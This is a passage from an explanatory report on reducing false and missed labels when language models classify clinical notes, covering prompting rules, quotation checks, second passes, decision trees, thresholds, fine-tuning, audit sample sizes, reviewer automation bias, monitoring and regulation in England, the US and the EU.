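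*LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) found that replacing long label names with letters such as "A" or "B" lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points on average. Constraining the models to the full names hardly changed their accuracy.

### Writing down the labelling rules

Almost every clinical list needs rules for negation, history, relatives and silence. For the four psychiatric labels used earlier, they might look like this:

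| Subject | Possible rule | False label it prevents | Omission it can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A denied symptom gets 0 | Ideation from "denies suicidal thoughts" | Ideation in a patient whose behaviour contradicts the denial |
| History | Attempts count at any time, ideation only if current | Ideation from an episode in 2015 | Current ideation that the note does not date |
| Relatives | Only the patient's own acts count, except for exposure | Attempt from a brother's suicide | Exposure, if the model ignores relatives altogether |
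| Not stated | No mention means 0 | Attempt guessed from severe depression | Attempt that the note describes only indirectly |

Rules that forbid an inference tend to reduce false labels, while rules that permit one tend to reduce omissions. The German stroke registry study shows the second effect. Asperger and colleagues had GPT-5.4 choose from 89 labels, with software that allowed only valid ones. They then wrote a fuller prompt with rules for clinical inference, a dictionary of the registry's abbreviations and guidance on how specific a label should be. The 1,000 entries they used for development have 1,787 reference labels, so the published scores imply these counts:

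| Prompt | Precision | Recall | False labels | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.3% | 83.3% | about 73 | about 298 |
| Fuller | 91.9% | 92.9% | about 146 | about 127 |

The fuller prompt doubled the number of false labels and cut missed labels by more than half. The ratio of predicted to true labels rose from 0.87 to 1.01. The fuller prompt is better unless a false label is more than about 2.4 times as harmful as a missed one. A hospital that writes diagnoses into records automatically might consider false labels that harmful and prefer the shorter prompt.

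Asperger and colleagues refined the prompt on the same 1,000 entries, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. The fuller prompt reached an F1 of 96.5% on the 300 further entries, but they did not run the first prompt on those, so it is unknown whether the trade-off between unsupported and missed labels would have been the same.

Anyone who uses the labels also needs the rules for assigning them. In this registry, "myocardial infarction" can include a raised troponin level, a blood marker of heart damage, and "infection" can include raised blood markers alone. Even if the model and the annotators agree on a "myocardial infarction" label based on raised troponin, a researcher who sees only the label will think that the patient had a heart attack.

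#### Rules that nobody wrote down

Annotators often follow conventions that aren't stated in the label's name. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) took 24 papers on classifying, scoring or ranking texts and replaced each paper's model with Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a question and returns a probability for every possible answer. Jev did worse than the original model on 34 of 46 test sets, and Šuppa and Kopčan attribute 18 of those 34 results mainly to an unstated convention.

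In one set of hateful posts, annotators used the label "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting hate groups as well as for incitement. Jev gave the label to 85 posts, while the annotators had given it to 150. A reader who knew only the label's name would attribute most of those omissions to an error by the model.

Adding sentences that stated the conventions raised scores by an average of only 2.5 points, while completely rewriting the questions with the help of labelled examples raised them by 14.4. The figure of 18 is also a judgement, since a language model drafted the causes and one of the two researchers checked them. Few of the 24 papers were about medicine.

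Šuppa and Kopčan also cite evidence that Jev can follow a label's name rather than its definition. If other models do the same, a clearer name may help when a longer definition doesn't. For example, "self-harm with intent to die" is harder to misread than "attempt" with a paragraph of explanation.

The meningioma study found signs that detailed, general rules helped GPT-5 more than example sentences, the usual alternative, did. But a model can fail to follow a rule, as the one Schipper and colleagues tested often did when a report didn't say how the pain began.

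### Asking for a quotation

A builder can also make the model copy the passage that supports each label. Software then searches the note for the passage and flags the label if there is no match. The search should ignore line breaks and extra spaces to avoid false alarms. *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome*, a plan for finding patients with a connective tissue disorder, has the model place tags around passages in the note itself. A program then discards any tagged passage that isn't in the note.

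Searching the note for the model's quotation catches made-up evidence, but a real quotation can still fail to support the label. A model could label a suicide attempt and quote "attempted suicide" from the sentence "Has never attempted suicide", and the quotation would pass the search. If the model had to quote whole sentences, the software would still accept this one, but a reviewer could easily spot the error. A complete sentence can also fail to support the label because it describes a relative, an old illness or a plan.

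*VERGE* (2026), a system that looks for symptoms of colorectal cancer in younger patients' notes, uses two checks. It first compares the wording of the passage quoted as evidence for a label with the note. A language model then uses the whole note to check whether the passage asserts the symptom, concerns the patient, refers to the right time and directly supports the label.

The two checks can give very different results. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) had 14 models answer 222 clinical questions from treatment guidelines and back every claim with a quotation. Claude Opus 5 supplied word-for-word quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. The gap should be smaller for labelling, because a claim in an answer may contain several details, all of which the quotation had to support. A label such as "cough" needs support for only one fact,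 although "current moderate depression" needs it for the diagnosis, the severity and the timing.

Deleting every label whose quotation fails the search would remove some correct ones, because a correct label can come with a faulty quotation, as Hoelzle and colleagues found. Sending these labels to a second check is safer. Some true labels depend on two sentences that are far apart, so the model should be able to quote more than one. A second check cannot find labels that the model never gave.

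### Checking each label a second time

In a second pass, a model reviews the labels from the first pass and decides which to keep. Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models*, using 106 teaching cases from a psychiatric casebook, with 163 diagnoses in total. Four models first listed the diagnoses for each case. Each model then compared its own diagnoses two at a time, decided whether both were necessary or one explained the other better, and dropped any diagnosis that lost a comparison.

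| Model | False diagnoses, before and after | Omissions, before and after | False diagnoses removed per correct one lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 133, 79 | 39, 42 | 18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 108, 72 | 38, 43 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86, 67 | 36, 42 | 3 |
| o3-pro | 48, 40 | 28, 37 | 0.9 |

The fewer false diagnoses a model made initially, the more correct diagnoses the second pass removed for each false one. The second pass is worthwhile for Gemini 2.5 Flash under almost any weighting of the two errors, but it helps o3-pro only if a false diagnosis is worse than a missed one. It removed only 17 of o3-pro's diagnoses, so the exact ratio for that model is uncertain. The pattern is still to be expected, because when a model makes few false diagnoses, most of the diagnoses the second pass can remove are correct.

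Sarma and colleagues report a significant rise in precision across the four models and no significant change in recall. Recall still fell for all four, and it could not have risen. If the second pass keeps a share $t$ of the correct labels, then

$$\text{recall after} = t \times \text{recall before}$$

and $t$ is at most 1. It was 98% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 93% for o3-pro.

The procedure also compared diagnoses in pairs, so it could not remove a false diagnosis that was the only one listed. In one case no diagnosis was correct, but every model gave at least one, and the procedure could never have emptied the list. The comparison prompt, as published, contains only the names of the two diagnoses and not the case. If the models saw nothing else, they judged which conditions usually explain each other, and could not have noticed a "denies" in the note that the first pass had overlooked. A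 second pass over clinical labels should include the note.

#### Searching for what the first pass missed

A second pass can recover missed labels only by checking labels that the first pass left out, and each check could add a false one. For example, if each note supports three of 30 possible labels and the first pass has a recall of 80%, it misses an average of 0.6 labels per note. If the second pass finds half of these and correctly rejects 97% of the 27 unsupported labels, it adds 0.3 true labels and 0.81 false ones per note, or 2.7 false labels for each true one.

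Searching for a few important labels is more promising. A psychiatric service could ask the model a second time only about suicide attempts and accept the extra reading. It should not rely on a model that only reviews the finished list of labels, because AI reviewers in Fox and colleagues' experiments detected omissions little better than chance.

### Following an expert's decision tree

A decision tree replaces the open question "Which diagnoses apply?" with a fixed series of narrower ones. For self-harm, the first question might be whether the note describes the patient deliberately injuring themselves. If not, the tree ends and neither the suicide attempt label nor the self-injury label applies. If so, the next question is whether the patient meant to die, according to the note. "Yes" leads to the attempt label, "no" to the self-injury label, and "not stated" to review by a person.

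In *Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance for psychiatric reasoning*, Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026) tested decision trees from a psychiatric handbook on cases from the same casebook. They turned the handbook's branches into yes/no questions whose answers led to a diagnosis. In *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions*, Dolan (2026) reports that the team used 93 cases, set some aside for refining the prompts and tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the rest.

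| GPT-4o | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 40.4% | 76.7% |
| Decision trees | 65.3% | 70.9% |

If these are pooled scores, then for every 100 true diagnoses in the cases, GPT-4o gave about 113 false ones when asked directly and about 38 with the trees. With the trees, it also missed about six more of the true diagnoses. That is roughly 13 fewer false diagnoses for each extra one missed, close to the best result of the second pass.

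The loss of recall was significant in four of the six experiments, but not for GPT-4o. The trees' structure makes some loss likely, because a correct diagnosis has to pass every question on its branch. If a model answers each of five questions correctly 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, a correct diagnosis will pass all five only 86% of the time. False diagnoses have to pass the same questions, which is why the trees remove so many of them.

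The questions needed revision because, according to Dolan, the models at first confused substance use with medication side effects and misread terms such as "ego-dystonic", which describes thoughts that feel alien to the person having them. Someone has to write and test a decision tree for each label, so the method suits a short list of labels with strict criteria better than a code book.

Newer models may also gain less from the tree. In the later experiment with the second pass, o3-pro had an average precision of 0.76 when asked directly without a tree, which was higher than GPT-4o's with one. The comparison is rough because the two studies did not use exactly the same cases. Both used tidy teaching cases, and Sarma told Dolan to expect much worse results in the real world.

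### Setting thresholds and referring doubtful cases

If a system produces a score for each label, its builder can choose a separate cut-off for each. Agarwal and colleagues trained classifiers on reports of medical device problems and, for each of the 1,154 labels, picked the cut-off with the highest F1 on a separate set of 71,271 reports. A hospital would do better to choose cut-offs based on how serious unsupported and missed labels are in its own work than to use F1.

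This method has far too few examples of the rarest labels to choose a reliable cut-off for each. The 181 rarest labels each occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the training reports, and at that frequency the tuning set would contain at most about seven examples of each. One shared cut-off for all rare labels would probably be safer.

#### Where the confidence score comes from

The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model how sure it is, but this worked very badly on the device reports. Agarwal and colleagues ranked reports by the model's confidence and removed the least certain first. They scored the ranking on a scale where 0 means no better than removing reports at random and 1 means the reports with the most errors are always removed first. Stated confidence scored 0.00 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.01 for Qwen3 235B, while a measure computed from the probabilities of the tokens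 they wrote scored 0.60 and 0.54.

Cook and Song compared the same kinds of score for 11 open models on five sets of non-clinical texts, where each text had one label. They measured how often a correct answer scored higher than a wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5. Scores from token probabilities reached 0.74 to 0.77, while stated confidence and the agreement between ten repeated answers reached only 0.57 to 0.66.

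A well-calibrated confidence score can still be of little use for finding errors. If a model is right 72% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 72%, it is perfectly calibrated, but the scores don't help a reviewer choose which answers to check. In Cook and Song's tests, confidence stated in words, from "not at all" to "completely" confident, had the best average calibration but separated right from wrong answers worse than token probabilities did. A team can improve calibration afterwards with a small set of labelled notes, but this will not make the scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

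Token probabilities are not always available, and GPT-5 did not provide them when Agarwal and colleagues tested it. Models that write out a long chain of reasoning before answering also had weak scores, with a median of 0.21 and only 0.05 for gpt-oss-120B. These models were the best at rare labels, but their token probabilities were the least useful for detecting mistakes.

Neither study solves a problem with multi-label classification. When a model writes a list of labels, the token probabilities partly reflect competition between labels, as Ma and colleagues showed. Asking a separate "true or false?" question about each label avoids this, and also produces a score for labels the model would have left out of the list. Agarwal and colleagues considered this too expensive for 1,154 labels, but it is practical for four or 29.

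#### Who should decide the doubtful cases

With reliable scores, a system can assign labels above one cut-off, leave out those below another and send the rest to a person. Let $r$ be the cost of one review, and suppose the reviewer is always right. Review is then the cheapest choice when $r$ is less than both $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$, the expected cost of assigning the label, and $p\,C_{FN}$, the expected cost of leaving it out. Rearranged, this means

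$$\frac{r}{C_{FN}} < p < 1 - \frac{r}{C_{FP}}$$

If the penalty is 0.5 for a review, 5 for a false label and 10 for a miss, a person should review every label with a probability between 5% and 90%. That could be a lot of reading. If the penalty for a review is 2, the range shrinks to between 20% and 60%.

Ali, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, tested referral on 5,000 orthopaedic records in English, Hindi and Punjabi, each belonging to one of six categories. The system referred a record if the classifier's confidence was low, if the text did not support the category or if the language looked likely to cause errors. It accepted 72.3% of the records and classified 84.4% of those correctly, compared with 71.5% when it accepted every record.

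Referring records to a reviewer reduced the number of errors accepted without review from about 1,425 to about 564. About 860 of the roughly 1,385 referred records were wrong, so a reviewer would find an error in about six out of ten. That is a good use of a reviewer's time, but an error rate of almost 16% among the accepted records is still too high for a problem list. The test was also retrospective, so no clinician reviewed the referred records.

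Referral does not always make up for a model's lower accuracy. Šuppa and Kopčan looked for a cut-off at which Jev's accepted answers would match the original paper's accuracy. Jev was behind on six test sets. On three of them, it usually matched the paper's accuracy while still answering 41% to 87% of the items. No cut-off worked on the other three.

### Further training and combining models

Fine-tuning can teach a model conventions from how annotators applied them, even if nobody wrote them down. It can also reduce unsupported and missed labels at the same time. When Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to write diagnosis codes, its precision and recall both improved, though its recall had started at only 5.5%.

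Šuppa and Kopčan compared the options when a team has 500 labelled examples and some more for validation. They measured how much of the gap between Jev with a plain prompt and the original paper's method each option closed:

| Method | Median share of the gap closed | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting Jev's probabilities | 23% | $0.04 |
| Fine-tuning a small, older type of model | 59% | 0.4 hours on a GPU |
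| Rewriting the questions automatically | 72% | $1.66 |
| Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 1 hour on a GPU |

One study fine-tuned Qwen with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. This looks like the strongest option for a hospital with a suitable graphics processor and 500 labelled notes, and the notes can stay in the hospital. But none of the 13 comparisons used clinical notes, and the scores do not show whether unsupported labels or missed labels became less common.

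Fine-tuning helps least with rare labels. Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on almost 300,000 device reports and compared it with GPT-5, which they only prompted with ten similar reports as examples. Both models had a macro-averaged F1 of 0.54. Llama scored higher on the most common labels (0.74 to 0.68), but GPT-5 scored higher on the rarest (0.34 to 0.12). A developer could use the fine-tuned model for common labels and the prompted one for rare labels, but would have to run both.

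A model that its developer has trained on medical text does not necessarily classify clinical text better than a general one. In the stroke registry, MedGemma 27B had an F1 of 64.4% with the first prompt, compared with 87.2% for Qwen 3.5 27B, a general model of the same size. Asperger and colleagues attribute this to the task requiring more than medical vocabulary, such as following instructions and handling several languages.

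#### Combining several models

Combining models changes the two errors in ways that depend on the voting rule. Take again a list with 27 absent labels per note, and models with a recall of 80% and a specificity of 97%. If their errors were independent, the results would be:

| Rule for giving a label | Recall | False labels per note |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 80% | 0.81 |
| Both of two models agree | 64% | 0.02 |
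| Either of two models gives it | 96% | 1.60 |
| At least two of three models agree | 90% | 0.07 |

A majority vote among three models should reduce both unsupported and missed labels if the models make different mistakes. But models often make the same mistakes, and voting can't correct a label that all three misunderstand in the same way. When Šuppa and Kopčan repeated their tests with models from three other companies, all three also fell short on every test set they tried where an unstated convention seemed to be the cause.

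*QUAD-LLM-MLTC* (Sakai and Lam, 2025) combined four models to label cancer research abstracts. One picked out key words, another paraphrased the text, GPT-4o classified the different versions, and the fourth supplied probabilities. Together they reached a micro-averaged F1 of 80.2% and did better than single models on most topics. The program that merges the four results has to learn from labelled abstracts, although the paper presents the method as needing no further training. For anyone with enough labels for that, fine-tuning one current model is also worth trying, since it is simpler to run and check.

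### Remedies and their effect on each error

| Remedy | Unsupported labels | Omissions | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow only valid labels | Stops invented labels; wrong valid ones remain | Little change, unless software deletes near matches | Invented codes close to zero; 19% of GPT-4.5's codes still wrong |
| Write down the rules | Fewer if the rules forbid inference, more if they permit it | The opposite | Stroke registry: precision 95.3% to 91.9%, recall 83.3% to 92.9% |
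| Require a quotation | Exposes made-up evidence | More, if a failed quotation deletes the label | Claude Opus 5: 98.0% of claims with exact quotations, 37.1% fully supported |
| Second pass | Fewer | More, unless it also searches for missing labels | Gemini 2.5 Flash: false diagnoses 133 to 79, omissions 39 to 42 |
| Decision trees | Far fewer | Somewhat more | GPT-4o: precision 40.4% to 65.3%, recall 76.7% to 70.9% |
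| Thresholds and referral | Fewer, if the scores are reliable | Fewer only if absent labels have scores too | Orthopaedic records: accuracy 71.5% to 84.4%, with 27.7% referred |
| Fine-tuning | Usually fewer | Usually fewer, but weak on rare labels | 97% of the gap closed with 500 labelled examples plus validation |
| Combining models | Fewer with a majority vote, if the models err differently | Fewer with a majority vote, if the models err differently | Four models merged by a trained program, on cancer abstracts: micro-averaged F1 of 80.2% |

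## Deciding whether a system is fit for use, and checking it afterwards

After reducing errors as far as it can, a hospital still has to decide whether the remaining ones are acceptable. Before anyone sees the test results, it should set a minimum recall and a minimum precision for each label that matters clinically. Precision is fairly easy to check because the team only has to review the labels the system gave, but checking recall takes much more work, both before and after launch, because the missed labels are scattered among thousands of notes the system did not flag.

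### Limits for each label

A system can pass on a single overall score even though it fails on an important label. A hospital that required only a pooled F1 of 0.75 would have accepted the model in the invented test of 100 psychiatric notes, although two in five of the model's suicide attempt labels were false.

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, argue that any combined score involves a judgement about which errors matter more, and that outsiders then find it hard to work out what the judgement was. Separate limits make it explicit. For the attempt label, they might look like this:

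| Use of the label | Minimum recall | Minimum precision |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician checks every flagged note | 95% | 20% |
| Software adds the label to the problem list | 60% | 95% |

The figures are only examples. At 20% precision, the clinician reads five flagged notes for each true case, which a suicide prevention team might accept. The model in the invented test had 90% recall and 60% precision for attempts, so it would fail for both uses.

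A hospital can also compare the system with the people who do the work now. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that the hospital must then decide whether to compare it with the average person or the best one, and whether it must do better on every measure or only on some. In their example, an AI system that replaces dermatologists' skin checks has to outperform the dermatologists, while one that supplements visits to a family doctor could be less accurate. By the same reasoning, a system that replaces medical coders needs stricter limits than one that suggests codes they may have overlooked.

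### How many notes a test needs

A test only estimates recall and precision, so a cautious team passes a system only if the unfavourable end of the confidence interval also meets the limit. For recall, only notes that support the label count. If a system finds all $n$ true cases in a test, the 95% upper limit $u$ on its miss rate (one-sided, since only a high miss rate is a concern) is the rate at which such luck would have a 5% chance:

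$$(1-u)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no misses among 60 true cases, the upper limit is 4.9%. If 2% of notes support the label, finding 60 cases takes about 3,000 randomly chosen notes. Each miss in the test raises the number:

| Misses in the test | True cases needed to show recall above 90% | Notes at 2% prevalence | True cases needed to show recall above 95% | Notes at 2% prevalence |
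|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 1,450 | 59 | 2,950 |
| 1 | 46 | 2,300 | 93 | 4,650 |
| 2 | 61 | 3,050 | 124 | 6,200 |
| 3 | 76 | 3,800 | 153 | 7,650 |

The smallest test that can show with 95% confidence that recall is above 95% will reject most good systems. A system with a true recall of 98% has only a 30% chance of finding all of 60 cases. If the test uses 153 cases and allows up to three misses, the same system has a 63% chance of passing. The team has to choose the size of the test in advance, because if it keeps adding notes until the system passes, the result no longer has 95% confidence.

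Measuring precision takes much less reading, even when the label is rare. If reviewers check 100 randomly chosen attempt labels and find 87 correct, the team can be 95% confident that precision is above 80%. The software has to process more notes to produce 100 labels for a rare condition, but reviewers only have to read the notes that received those labels.

These calculations assume that the notes are independent. Ten notes about one patient may repeat the same sentence, so it is safer to use one note per patient. The required sample size also applies to each group of patients separately, so a hospital that wants to know whether recall is above 95% for notes in Spanish needs about 60 true cases among those notes.

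The test notes should also be recent. Agarwal and colleagues trained their models on device reports up to 2023 and tested them on reports from July 2024 to June 2025. This resembles actual use, where a system always works on notes written after its training, and it reduces the risk that a model has already seen the test material. They also dropped labels introduced after 2023, so their scores don't measure performance on new labels, which a system in use would eventually have to handle.

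### Reading more of the notes that matter

A team can reduce the reading by choosing more notes that are likely to support a rare label. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 notes, and a search for words such as "overdose" picks out 1,000 of them. Reviewers read 500 notes from each group, without seeing the system's labels:

| | Notes with a search word | Other notes |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 |
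| Read | 500 | 500 |
| Weight (total divided by read) | 2 | 18 |
| Correct labels | 86 | 0 |
| Omissions | 4 | 1 |
| False labels | 60 | 6 |

The reviewers find 91 true cases in 1,000 notes, while a random sample of that size would contain about 20. But the sample no longer resembles the hospital's notes, so the team has to multiply each count by the weight of its group before calculating the scores. With $w_h$ as the weight of group $h$,

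$$\text{recall} = \frac{\sum_h w_h\,TP_h}{\sum_h w_h\,(TP_h+FN_h)} = \frac{172}{172+8+18} = 87\%$$

Without the weights, recall would appear to be 95%. Precision is 43% with the weights and 57% without them.

The one omission found among the notes without a search word accounts for 18 of the estimated 26 omissions. The estimated recall would be 96% if the reviewers had not drawn that note, and 80% if they had drawn one more like it. Enriched sampling therefore gives a precise estimate for notes that contain the search words and an imprecise one for the rest. The team can improve the recall estimate by broadening the search or by reading more of the notes without a search word.

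How the team picks the extra notes also matters. When Asperger and colleagues added 300 registry entries, they oversampled those for which the model had predicted any of 22 rare labels. This gives more examples for checking the precision of those labels. But entries where the model missed a rare label would still enter the sample only by chance, so recall for the rare labels remains uncertain.

### Finding omissions among unflagged notes

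Reviewing only the labels a system gives measures its precision but cannot find the labels it missed. Many hospitals will be tempted to check a system this way because staff look at those labels anyway. In the earlier example of a rare label, the system flags 484 of 10,000 notes, 190 of them correctly, and misses ten cases among the other 9,516. Reading all 484 flagged notes shows that precision is 39%, but those notes would look the same if the system had missed 200 cases, which would lower its recall from 95% to 49%.

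Reading some unflagged notes at random helps less than one might expect. A sample of 500 contains an average of

$$10 \times \frac{500}{9516} \approx 0.5$$

omissions, and there is a 58% chance that it contains none. If the reviewers find none, the 95% upper limit is about 57 omissions among all the unflagged notes, so recall could still be as low as 77%. To show that recall is above 90%, they would have to read about 1,200 unflagged notes without finding an omission. With ten real omissions, they would find at least one about three times out of four, and would then need to read still more.

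*Keyword searches* reduce the number of notes reviewers must read to find each omission. If a search of the unflagged notes returns 400 that contain eight of the ten omissions, reviewers find one for every 50 notes they read, compared with one for every 950 in a random sample. The search should include abbreviations and informal phrases. It will still miss attempts that a note describes only indirectly, which the model is also more likely to miss, so the team should also read a random sample of the remaining notes.

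*A second system* can point to notes that the first one missed, and reviewers then read the notes that only the second system flagged. The overlap between the two also gives an estimate of recall. If reviewers confirm 160 of the second system's cases, and the first system had found 152 of these, its recall is roughly

$$\frac{152}{160} = 95\%$$

The estimate is right only if the two systems miss cases independently. Language models often fail on the same sentences, in which case the estimate is too high. A second system of a different kind, such as a word search or a classifier the hospital trained, probably shares fewer mistakes with the first.

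*Linkage to other records* can identify notes to check for missed labels, however the notes are worded. If a patient arrives in the emergency department after an overdose, a reviewer can check whether earlier notes described a previous attempt that the system missed. The overdose alone does not show that the system missed anything, because the notes may never have mentioned an attempt.

Asperger and colleagues checked a model's labels by linking them to structured fields in the registry. Of 1,088 death labels from free text, 1,048 (96.3%) matched a death recorded in those fields at the same point in the patient's care. Other complications would be much harder to check this way. Only 732 of 16,359 instances appeared in both the free text and the structured fields, partly because many complications had no field of their own. A missing structured entry is therefore weak evidence that a label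 is wrong, and linkage is suitable only for events that both sources should record.

### How well reviewers catch wrong labels

Limits for the model alone are not enough if a person makes the final decision, because that person may accept wrong labels. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides its effects into commission errors, where a clinician follows wrong advice, and omission errors, where a clinician fails to act because the AI did not prompt them. An unsupported label can cause a commission error, and a missed label can cause an omission error.

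*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly fell sharply:

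| Experience | Usual accuracy | Accuracy when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures probably overstate the effect for labels, because rating a mammogram takes judgement, whereas a reviewer can often check a label by reading one sentence. But the radiologists had to look at the image, while a busy clinician may accept a label without opening the note.

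*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, found a smaller effect. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong, or by 9.6 among students. At those rates, the AI helps on average if it is right more than about a quarter of the time, or 42% for students. So reviewers can trust the AI too much and still do better with it than without it. But for a rare label with a precision of 39%, inexperienced reviewers might do worse with the AI.

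The most relevant trial for labelling is *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding*. Over 13 weeks, ten certified coding specialists worked with and without codes suggested by a language model. The suggestions made them significantly faster, and their accuracy did not fall. This is encouraging for hospitals with professional coders, but ten people is a small sample, and the coders might have accepted some false codes while finding correct ones they would have missed on their own, leaving average accuracy unchanged.

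Reviewers can also be too sceptical. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians frequently dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their first impression. A reviewer who rejects a correct label creates an omission, so an audit should include some of the rejected labels.

A hospital can estimate from its own records how many false labels reviewers catch. If a careful audit shows that 61% of the system's labels are false, attentive reviewers should reject about 61% of all labels. If they reject only 20%, they catch at most a third of the false ones, even if every rejection is correct. A high acceptance rate is therefore no evidence of quality unless the team has measured precision separately.

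### Monitoring after launch

The simplest thing to monitor is how often the system gives each label. A sudden jump or drop usually means something has changed, such as the patients, the notes or the software. For example, a new note template might add the line "Previous suicide attempts: Y / N" to every note, and the model might start treating the question as a finding. Running the system on a few hundred notes in the new format before staff start using it would catch this.

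A steady rate is much weaker evidence that the system still works. Suppose the system with a precision of 39% checks 5,000 notes a month, of which 100 support the label. It gives 95 correct labels and 147 false ones, 242 in total. If its recall falls from 95% to 75%, it will miss 25 patients a month instead of five, but the total will fall by only 20, to 222. That drop is within the normal monthly variation of about 30 either way. False labels make such changes harder to detect, so monitoring rates works worst for rare labels with low precision, including many of those used for screening.

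#### Changing the model or the prompt

A newer version of a model can be worse for a given purpose. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B missed more diagnoses than the version before it. A hospital that uses a model over the internet should choose a fixed version, if the provider offers one, so that the model does not change without notice.

Before switching to a new model version, the team can run the old and new versions on the same recent notes and read only those where the labels differ, counting the false labels and omissions the switch would add or remove. Notes with matching labels cannot affect the comparison, because both versions are right or both are wrong. This count leaves out the errors that both versions make, so the new version still has to meet the original limits. The same comparison works for a change to the prompt, the label list or the software that processes the answers.

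#### Repeating the audit

Some changes happen too gradually to notice, so the team should repeat the audit on a schedule. Asperger and colleagues recommend periodic audits for stroke registries. Each audit needs to include unflagged notes as well as flagged ones. Reading 300 unflagged notes a quarter gives 1,200 a year, about the number needed in the example above to show a recall over 90% if reviewers find no omissions. Quarterly counts can be combined only while the system stays the same, so the count has to restart after a major change.

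Codes from everyday work cost nothing extra, but they become a poor substitute for an audit once staff start accepting the system's suggestions, because some of the codes are then the system's own labels. The system's score against them will tend to rise even if its accuracy doesn't.

The team should also decide in advance what happens if the system's performance falls below a limit. The system might stop adding diagnoses to records automatically but keep suggesting them to clinicians. Someone needs the authority to make this change the same day, and a way to find and correct the labels the system has already entered.

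### What regulators require

Regulators in England, the United States and the European Union mostly require developers or hospitals to assess the risks, explain how the system works and justify its accuracy. They do not set a minimum recall or precision for clinical labels. The rules that apply depend largely on what the labels are used for.

#### England

Two standards cover health software in England. DCB0129 requires manufacturers to manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. DCB0160 requires organisations that use the software to do their own risk assessment, as NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* explains, so a hospital cannot rely on the manufacturer's alone. A sensible assessment would treat false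 and missed suicide attempt labels as separate hazards, with a limit for each.

The current versions date from 2018, and health bodies must "have regard to" them. Changes to the law in 2025 and 2026 allow future versions to carry a duty to comply, which can extend to IT suppliers. Participants in focus groups held by NHS England in 2025 said the standards lacked rules on AI and needed stronger rules on monitoring after launch. A public consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*, and NHS England plans to publish its findings before it revises the standards. Until then, the audits described above are largely up to each hospital.

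#### United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical decision support software as a medical device. Its nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains which software is exempt. Among other requirements, exempt software must let health professionals review the basis for its recommendations themselves, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

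Part of FDA's reasoning is automation bias, which it expects to get worse when decisions are urgent because people have less time to consider other information. Software that analyses a patient's information and raises an alarm about a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, therefore remains a device. An alert about an immediate suicide risk would probably count as one too. A list of possible diagnoses that a doctor can check without time pressure has a better chance of being exempt, especially if each diagnosis comes with the passage that supports it.

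One of FDA's examples shows that an overall score is not enough for this exemption. The software in the example suggests follow-up after a mammogram, based on the report and other medical records. Its developer discloses that the software was trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites and summarizes its performance. FDA still considers it a device, because doctors cannot tell which information it used, which factors drove the recommendation or whether the results apply to their patients. The developer of a labelling system could answer part of that objection by reporting separate results for each label and each kind of note.

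#### European Union

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy". Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that accuracy here means how well a system does its intended task, and that the law does not specify a score. Developers must list and justify the accuracy measures they used, and report the expected accuracy overall and for relevant groups of people. Organisations that use a system must monitor its performance. The law does not explicitly require separate figures for false positives and false negatives, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that the same reasoning would support reporting them.

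These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them because technical standards and national oversight were late (European Parliament and Council, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Medical devices belong to the second group if an outside body has to assess them before sale. The amendment also allows the European Commission to drop individual duties where the law on a product already gives equal protection, so the requirements for medical software may still change. A system that only assigns billing codes would probably not count as a medical device, even if it produced many false codes.
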